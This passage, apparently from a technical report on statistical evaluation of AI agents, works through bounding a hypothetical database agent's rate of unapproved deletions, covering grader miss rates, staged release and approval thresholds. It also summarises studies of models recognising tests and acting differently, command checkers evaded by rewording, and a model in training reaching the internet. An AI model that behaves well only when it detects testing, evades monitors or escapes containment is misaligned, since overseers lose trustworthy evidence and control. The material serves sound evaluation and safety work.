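Bowyer and colleagues also favour modelling the groups directly. Of the intervals they compared on grouped questions, only one had the right coverage at every sample size, and it came from a Bayesian model of the groups.

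A more cautious approach is to count scenarios instead of runs. At least one failure in ten runs of a scenario is at least as likely as a failure in one run. If 300 independently drawn scenarios are all clean, the upper bound on the chance of any failure in ten runs is 3/300, or 1%, and the same bound applies to the failure rate per run. This approach doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it raises the limit from 998 deletions a month to about 10,000.

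More repeats would barely help, because with ρ at 0.5, any number of runs of one scenario is worth at most two independent runs (1/ρ). Spending the same $6,000 on 3,000 different scenarios would bring the bound back to 0.1%, provided they really are different. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often generate prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has completed only one trial.

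Published results often omit the information readers need to make these corrections. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

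### Failures the grader misses

If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, it will report them at a rate of sp instead of p. A clean record then limits sp to about 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

3/(ns).

With s at 0.8, the database agent's bound rises from 0.10% to 0.125%, or about 1,250 deletions a month.

Testers can estimate s by seeding failures, which means inserting a failure into copies of correct runs and counting how many copies the grader flags. Ghafouri (2026) did this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* for agents that work with simulated patient records. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight language models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

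The judges flagged 71% to 96% of the faulty copies when they could read the whole run. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell the copies from the originals, and they flagged 56% of the originals.

The test needs the originals, because a grader that flags 40% of everything will flag 40% of the seeded failures without detecting any of them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, although it had no way to detect those faults. Mohammadi and Ghafouri both subtract the flag rate for the originals from the flag rate for the faulty copies.

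An overall catch rate can also hide large differences between types of failure. On average, Ghafouri's judges caught 98% of wrong-patient errors but only 49% of cases in which the agent misreported a value from the record. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had detected that a value contradicted the record but still passed the run. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of all errors but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks. The failure to catch skipped checks should concern the database company most, because skipping an approval is a similar error.

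Other measurements vary just as widely. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, compared a language-model judge with fixed checks in code. The judge could read every tool call and the source code of the checks, yet it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the fixed checks caught. It still missed all 12 when it was also given the server logs. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory, the judge caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality but only 55 of 64 breaches of authorization, the category closest to an unapproved deletion.

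Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. In 100 simulated conversations, people found 23 defects and the automated gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so the notes had no effect. Testers should therefore check both that the judge detects a seeded failure and that the failure blocks the release.

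| Grader | Failures it should have caught | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges, Ghafouri | 416 seeded clinical errors | 4% to 29% |
| Judge in *Claw-Eval* | 27 safety violations | 44% |
| Judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* | 64 authorization breaches | 14% |
| Judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* | 62 confidentiality breaches | 2% |
| Automated gate, Zhang and colleagues | 23 defects found by people | 100% |

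The bound has to allow for uncertainty in the estimate of s. Suppose the company seeds 100 failures and the grader catches 80. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for the clean runs and 2.5% for the grader. The clean runs then give a bound of 0.123%, and the lower limit on s is 0.708. Dividing 0.123% by 0.708 gives an adjusted bound of 0.174%, compared with 0.125% if the company assumed that s was 0.8.

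With fewer seeded failures, uncertainty about s can outweigh everything else. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues' gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which gives a 95% interval for s of 6% to 55%. Over that range, the bound from 3,000 clean runs varies from 0.18% to 1.6%, and there is no bound if s could be zero.

Adding judges helps less than their individual miss rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same failures. A majority vote of Ghafouri's six judges caught 87% of the errors. A rule-based checker caught only 71%, but it missed different errors from the judges. It found every skipped laboratory check and none of the wrong clinical codes. Together, the checker and the majority vote caught 97%. Asking the same judge again adds very little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model carried only as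 much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

More test runs can compensate for a grader that misses failures at random. If the grader catches 80% of failures (s = 0.8), the company needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the grader never detects a certain type of failure, more runs won't help, and the company needs a different grader.

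### Tests that differ from use

A clean record is evidence about the tasks and conditions in the tests. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the tests to deployment, a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Every failure might occur on tasks that the tests almost never include.

Even a small gap can dominate the bound. Suppose 1% of the database agent's production runs are longer than any test. The tests provide no evidence about those runs, so in the worst case all of them fail, and the bound becomes

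0.99 × 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%.

More tests of the same length would reduce only the first term. The company would have to test longer runs or find another reason to believe they are safe.

Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary traffic, although they may resemble real attacks.

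Simulated tools can introduce differences that are harder to notice. The patient-record server in Ghafouri's experiments acknowledges an order but does not save it. An agent that checked for its order would not find it and might place it again, which it would have no reason to do with a working server.

A mismatch can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent work in a command-line sandbox for up to seven steps before a second agent took over its files. The second agent broke the sandbox's policy in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace and about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. Both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, so multiplying their separate rates would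 have been misleading here too.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which kind each was. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

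Li and colleagues also summarise measurements from 2025. In a study by Needham and colleagues, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on behaviour, but they note that a model might behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it expects its actions to have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the tests measured.

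Some experiments have changed what the model believes about whether it is being tested or monitored. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models, although most had shown few clear signs of evaluation awareness without the sentence. Zhao and colleagues added a notice to their agent's prompt saying that a monitor could block its commands. The agent then abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than its earlier behaviour had predicted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activations in six open models that indicated whether they were in a test. For one model family, altering these activations affected behaviour more at each successive stage of training.

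An agent that recognises tests weakens a clean record in much the same way as a grader that misses failures. Suppose the database agent recognises 90% of tests and never deletes data in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 runs then show how it behaves when it treats the work as real, and the bound on its failure rate in such work rises to 1%.

The agent might also mistake real work for a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, models labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. If the database agent made the same mistake and was equally careful in those runs, its overall bound would be 0.5% instead of 1%. But if it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would give a bound. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all its results reflect that one choice, so extra tests add little.

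More realistic tests would help. The company could replay real tasks from production, but a replayed conversation still contains the old model's replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affected whether other models took it for a test, even after the researchers had regenerated its last nine messages.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model that testers know to be capable of the harmful behaviour. The database company could train a version of its agent to delete data without approval and measure how often the tests expose it. If they rarely do, a clean record for the real agent is weak evidence of safety. Testers could still overestimate how well the tests work if the control misbehaves openly but the real agent behaves better whenever it detects a test.

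### Evidence from an earlier version

Each time the company changes the agent, it has to decide which of its old test runs still count. Zhao and colleagues propose replaying the logs of old runs to see where the change would have made a difference.

Suppose the company adds a check on the agent's commands. If the check would have allowed every command in an old run, that run's result is still valid. If the check would have ended the run, only what the agent did before that point counts. But if the check would have refused a command and let the agent try something else, testers cannot tell from the log what the agent would have done next, so they have to restore a saved copy of the system from just before the refusal and run the agent again from there.

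Zhao and colleagues tried this with two checks that let the agent try again, using a log of 7,200 runs. They decided in advance to approve a check only if they could show that the agent would break the sandbox's policy in at most 25% of runs and complete its task in at least 37%.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
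| Policy violations, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Policy violations, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and in live tests | Declined | Approved |

The reruns settled both decisions, which the log alone could not do, and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to settle them. But these results come from a sandbox where the violation rate was more than a hundred times the rates that concern the database company. Zhao and colleagues aimed to match the live results to within 1.5 percentage points, which is 15 times the company's bound of 0.1%.

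If the record is clean, the company can apply the same method by counting. Suppose the new check would have refused a command in 60 of the 3,000 clean runs. The other 2,940 remain valid. Rerunning the 60 from the point of refusal would cost at most $120, and if they are all clean, the company has 3,000 clean runs again. If it skips the reruns, it must allow for all 60 ending in a deletion, so the bound will be above 2%. Longer runs need more reruns. When Zhao and colleagues extended their runs to 40 steps, the share that a retry check left unchanged fell from 77% to 57%.

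When Zhao and colleagues replayed the inputs from 99 logged runs on a new model, it reproduced none of the runs, although the original model reproduced them all.

The table applies their reasoning to the database agent. Zhao and colleagues did not test the rows on tools, prompts and graders.

| Change | Old clean runs that still count |
|---|---|
| A check that ends the run | All of them |
| A check that refuses a command and lets the agent continue | Those in which it would have refused nothing |
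| A tool that works differently but has the same description | Those that never used the tool |
| A new prompt or tool description | Probably none, because the model reads it before its first action |
| A new model | Only those that it reproduces exactly |
| A new grader | All of them, if it also passes the old transcripts |

If an old run contained a failure, the log has to show whether the failure happened before or after the new check would have ended the run. Without that information, the lowest limit on violations Zhao and colleagues could certify for one check rose from 6.4% to 15.9%.

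The table also assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent has no information about the new check. The first assumption fails if a provider updates a model without changing its name, which the company might not notice. The second fails if the agent's prompt mentions the check.

More runs of the old version cannot replace tests of a new model. Unless the company can argue that the new model is no worse than the old one, it needs another 3,000 runs on the new model.

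## What a clean adversarial suite implies about deployment, with a combined test plan

A targeted suite consists mostly of situations that are rare in use. If the database agent passes all 1,200 of its targeted runs, the company has evidence of how it behaves in those situations. To predict how many prohibited actions to expect over a million production runs a month, the company also needs to know how often each situation arises and what it can assume about the situations it did not test.

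### Adding up the conditions

Suppose every production run falls under exactly one condition. Let w₁ be the share of runs under condition 1 and p₁ the failure rate there, and so on up to condition k. The failure rate in deployment is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Suppose hazardous conditions make up 1% of the agent's work, and the company uses all 3,000 runs to test them, each in proportion to how often it occurs. If every run is clean, the failure rate under those conditions is at most about 0.1%. They add at most a hundredth of that to the overall rate, or about one in 100,000, which is ten deletions a month. But the company has not tested the other 99% of the work, so the agent could delete data in every ordinary run and still have the same test record.

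The company could instead divide the work into three conditions and give each 1,000 runs. All three bounds must hold at once, so the company splits the 5% chance of error among them. If every run is clean, each condition gets a bound of 0.41%. The overall rate is an average of the three rates, so it is also at most 0.41%, or about 4,100 deletions a month. A representative sample of 3,000 clean runs gives a bound of 0.1%, or 998 deletions a month.

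If the company knows how common each condition is, it can get a tighter bound by treating all the runs as one test. In the worst case, every failure falls under the condition with the fewest test runs relative to its share of use. For rare failures, the bound is then about three times the largest value of w/n, where w is a condition's share of use and n is its number of test runs. If the three conditions make up 98%, 1% and 1% of use, 1,000 runs of each give 3 × 0.98/1,000, or 0.29%. Without further assumptions, the bound is lowest when the company tests each condition in proportion to its use, as in a representative sample, which brings it back to 0.1%.

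### When targeted runs limit the overall rate

Most people would expect ordinary work to be safer than work under hazardous conditions. If the failure rate in ordinary work is at most r times the rate under hazardous conditions, 3,000 clean hazardous runs limit the overall rate to

(0.01 + 0.99r) × 0.000998.

| Failure rate in ordinary work, compared with hazardous conditions | Upper bound on deletions a month |
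|---|---|
| No assumption | nearly a million |
| No higher | 998 |
| At most a tenth | 109 |
| At most a hundredth | 20 |
| At most a thousandth | 11 |

The assumption in the second row, that ordinary work is no more dangerous than the hazardous cases, is enough to make targeted runs as good as random ones. But it could be false, because the agent may be more careful when a case is obviously suspicious, and may more easily recognise a contrived case as a test.

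Past failures are one source of evidence that the listed conditions cover most unapproved deletions. If an earlier version made 20 unapproved deletions, all under listed conditions, then at 95% confidence at most 14% of that version's unapproved deletions occur under other conditions. But developers then fix the system's behavior under the listed conditions. Suppose the old version made 86 unapproved deletions a month under those conditions and 14 elsewhere, and the fixes reduce the 86 to one. The new version will do very well on the targeted suite, but 14 of its 15 monthly unapproved deletions will come from conditions the suite doesn't cover.

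A technical restriction is better support. If 95% of the agent's tasks only read data, the company can run them with credentials that cannot delete anything. Those tasks then cannot cause a deletion unless the agent finds other credentials. The company can draw all 3,000 runs at random from the remaining 5%, and a clean record would support an upper bound of about 50 deletions a month instead of 998. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* similarly recommends pairing a driverless car's learned system with a conventional safety subsystem that engineers can verify rigorously.

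Being fairly sure that one condition is safer than another does not help much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and an assessor who is 80% confident that a second city is safer. The car would need to drive another 69 million miles in the second city before the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers there.

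### Conditions nobody listed

The company cannot put a condition into the sum if nobody has thought of it. It can, however, estimate how much of the agent's work consists of kinds of task that its sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate works for kinds of task as well as kinds of failure, and puts that share at

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

To see why this works, suppose a kind of task makes up a share a of production. It appears exactly once in n random runs with probability na(1 − a)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives the average value of the estimate, Σ a(1 − a)^(n−1). The probability that a kind is absent from the first n runs and appears in the next is a(1 − a)^n, so the average probability that the next run is of a new kind is Σ a(1 − a)^n, which is almost equal to the first sum.

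If the company sorts 1,800 random production tasks into kinds and finds 36 kinds with only one example, about 2% of future runs, or 20,000 a month, will be of kinds that weren't in the sample.

Ecologists use this estimate for the chance that the next animal they observe belongs to an undiscovered species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, the automated testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image library and recorded the path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to about eight in ten million, and Böhme suggests a tester should probably stop there.

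No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have to involve behaviour the fuzzer had not yet seen. Böhme therefore uses the same figure as an upper limit on the chance of a crash. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a limit about 30 times lower from the same results. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing how much of a program's behaviour remains untested than for bounding its failure rate.

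It is also imprecise with few runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With probability 1 − γ, the error after N runs is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 1,800 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 12 percentage points, so the company's 2% could be as high as 14%. Typical errors are smaller, but guaranteeing the estimate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million runs. The company also needs more than one example of each kind before it can call that kind tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to this problem by measuring the share of use for which the data contain fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

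Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they may care most about new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when the chance of a new kind is low enough to stop testing. In the rule, a gambler bets that this chance is below some value u. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each run with one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the chance were u or higher, the gambler would not gain on average, so a large gain is evidence that it is lower. The chance falls as testers discover more kinds, so the method also includes bets that start later and do not carry the early losses.

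Testers can check this bound after every run and stop whenever they like. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing. But it leaves out failures of a kind already seen. For an action as serious as deleting production data, that omission is acceptable only if the developers have fixed those failures.

Good–Turing requires random samples from the distribution being studied, which an adversarial suite does not provide. The database company runs each of its 20 cases 60 times. No case appears exactly once, so the estimated share of unseen conditions is zero. If the company had written 1,200 cases and run each once, the estimate would have been 100%. Both figures result from how the testers planned the suite, so neither estimates the share of unseen conditions in production.

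Adaptive searches add another problem because they change what they sample as they go. In Böhme's example, an extrapolation made ten minutes in predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. It actually covered 83.3%. In longer trials on six programs, the errors shrank as the fuzzer generated more inputs. Even then, the estimates applied only to inputs the fuzzer could generate.

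*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a narrower claim that fuzzing can support, about the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed. The claim applies only to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. A red team could make a similar claim about attackers who search the same way it did, but not about ordinary customers with unusual databases.

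Li and colleagues extend their method to tests drawn from a different distribution. But as with importance sampling, no correction can account for a condition the tests could never produce.

### A plan for the database agent

The company splits its budget between random and targeted runs. It also checks the grader and the approval system, which takes no further agent runs.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Cost of agent runs | Result in this example |
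|---|---|---|---|
| Random production tasks | 1,800 runs | $3,600 | No unapproved deletions |
| Targeted tests under a zero-tolerance gate | 20 cases, 60 runs each | $2,400 | No unapproved deletions |
| Seeded failures | 300 altered transcripts and their 300 originals | none | Grader flags all 300 altered transcripts and no originals |
| Approval check | 400 commands sent directly to the check, plus a code review | none | All 400 decisions correct |

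The 1,800 random runs each use a different task. During both sets of runs, the approval check records commands without blocking them, so the grader can count every unapproved deletion the agent attempts.

The random runs alone give an upper bound of 0.166%, but the company also has to allow for failures that the grader might miss. It seeds 60 failures of each of five types, such as overwritten tables and deleted backups, and the grader catches them all. If the company splits the 5% error allowance equally between the grader and the random runs, it can conclude that the grader catches at least 98.8% of such failures, and the bound rises to 0.207%. At a million runs a month, that allows up to about 2,070 attempted deletions.

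If the company had used all 3,000 runs as random tests, the bound before the grader correction would have been 998 a month instead of 1,663. Using some for targeted tests weakens the bound but gives the company a much better chance of finding dangers it already suspects. Suppose one of the 20 cases arises in one production run in 2,000, and the agent fails 5% of the time there, causing 25 deletions a month. The 60 targeted runs of that case would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 3% for another 1,200 random runs.

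The 400 commands cover every combination of ten kinds of deletion, eight kinds of target and five states of approval: none, expired, already used, issued for another target, and valid. The check should allow only the 80 commands with valid approval.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to enforce these rules. An approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact request. Just before the request goes out, a separate program reconstructs it from what the agent is about to send and compares it with the pass. The program then marks the pass as used and records the decision in a single database transaction. If the target has changed, the agent needs a new approval. But the pass does not show that the facts behind the approval are still true. For example, customers might have started writing to a database after a manager approved its deletion. Wang also notes that if two regions keep separate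 records of used passes, each could accept a copy of the same pass.

A check that looks for dangerous commands can also miss unfamiliar wording. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that did not change their effect. Their own command checker recognised every command wrapped inside another, but none that were split into a download step and a later execution step. Its average detection rate across the eight techniques was 52%. This is another reason for the database company to take deletion rights away from the agent. It can give them to the approval service instead.

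The company can accept 100 deletions a month, so the check would have to stop at least 95% of 2,070 attempts. The argument for release therefore depends heavily on the check. If read-only credentials covered 95% of tasks and the 1,800 random runs were drawn from the other 5%, the bound on attempts would be about 104 a month, and the check would have to stop only a few of them.

### What the evaluator can write

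After these results, the evaluator can write:

"Version 4 attempted no unapproved deletions in 1,800 tasks sampled at random from September's production traffic. If future tasks resemble September's, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such attempts is 0.21% of runs."

The evaluator can add that version 4 attempted none in 60 runs of each of 20 listed hazardous cases. But the evaluator cannot write:

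"Version 4 completed 3,000 tests without an unapproved deletion, so its failure rate is below 0.1%."

This sentence treats the 1,200 targeted runs as if they were random ones. Apart from the correction for the grader, that would be justified if the targeted cases were, on average, at least as dangerous as the agent's normal work. An evaluator who believes they are should say so and defend the assumption.

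| Other tempting claims | Why the results do not support them |
|---|---|
| "It fails in less than 0.25% of hazardous situations." | This applies only to the suite's equal mix of 20 cases. In any single case, the rate could be 4.9%. |
| "We tested every hazardous condition." | The suite covers a written list, and only half of the sets of three conditions on it. |
| "The approval check makes data loss impossible." | The 400 commands tested the check's decisions, not whether the agent can get round it. |

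### Releasing in stages

Production use can supply the random runs that the company could not afford to do in testing. Suppose the company gives the agent 1% of its traffic for three months, 10% for the next three, and then all of it, and the agent makes no unapproved deletions.

| Share of traffic | Runs a month | Clean runs so far | Upper bound on deletions in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
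| 1% | 10,000 | 1,800 | 17 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 31,800 | 9 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 331,800 | 9 |
| 100%, after three months | 1,000,000 | 3,331,800 | 0.9 |

Traffic grows a hundredfold while the number of deletions the company cannot rule out stays roughly level or falls. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a more formal version by Bishop and colleagues. They tie each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period, which they call the confidence horizon.

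The calculation assumes that the early traffic is a random sample of all traffic. If the company starts with its most careful customers, their clean record will reveal little about the others. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every deletion. The agent must stay unchanged for six months before it reaches full traffic, or the count may have to restart.

One confirmed unapproved deletion should trigger withdrawal. The company could remove the agent's write access for every customer, then return to the 1% stage with a count of zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would make its first deletion after about three days at 1% of traffic. If the company stopped it promptly, the agent would probably delete only one or two databases, compared with 1,000 a month at full traffic. Speed matters more at the later stages, because at full traffic a day's delay in noticing a deletion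 would allow another 33,000 runs.

OpenAI also relies on different safeguards at different stages. It depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then gives more weight to the model's own alignment and to system-level controls as access widens. In September 2026, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

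### When the agent can act without approval

The same calculation can determine when a person no longer needs to approve each action. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes a system for such approvals, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose choosing a tolerable failure rate for each type of action and using the zero-failure formula to set the number of clean approvals required.

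| Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals before an agent with exactly that failure rate qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

They suggest 10% for actions such as writing documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands and 2% for changes to business logic. The last row only illustrates a stricter tolerance. But by default, their own product requires only ten approvals for any type of action that it allows to run unattended.

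The last column is larger because each rejection resets the count to zero. Taneja and Weber present this as a burden on the people who approve the actions, but resetting the count also has the same flaw as restarting a test after each failure. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass the 59-approval threshold after about 5,000 approvals on average. A sequential test would avoid this by counting earlier failures.

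Taneja and Weber also warn that a clean record may be evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. This seems partly too pessimistic, since any bad action the reviewer catches resets the count. But the record cannot include bad actions the reviewer mistakenly approved, and people who see hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

For the database agent, 598 clean approvals could be enough for an action that is easy to reverse, such as adding an index, but would be far too few for deletions, since 0.5% of a million monthly runs is 5,000. Taneja and Weber always require approval for destructive commands, even after a long clean record, because the record does not make lost data recoverable.

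### Customers who bear the risk

The obvious objection to staged release is that it uses the company's customers as testers. In the first month, at 1% of traffic, the company cannot rule out 17 attempted deletions, and any that get past the approval check will destroy somebody's data.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, defend releasing a system under this kind of uncertainty. They argue that developers may be unable to show before release that a learned system will meet its safety target for its whole life. They would allow release if the expected safety is acceptable, even though the real risk might be higher, as long as developers can rely on feedback from use to reduce the uncertainty aggressively.

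This argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the escapes of unreleased models to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. A database company's customers can agree to an early release, but the people whose records those customers hold usually cannot.

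The company can reduce the risk to both groups. It can tell the first customers what the tests did not rule out and compensate them for any losses. It can also keep backups that the agent cannot reach, which PocketOS did not have. A deletion would then usually cause some hours of disruption and a small loss of recent data.

The company can also take on more of the risk itself by running the agent on copies of real databases before giving it any live ones. Another 28,200 runs would cost $56,400. If all were clean, the company would start the 1% stage with 30,000 random runs instead of 1,800, and the bound on deletions in the first month would fall from 17 to one.
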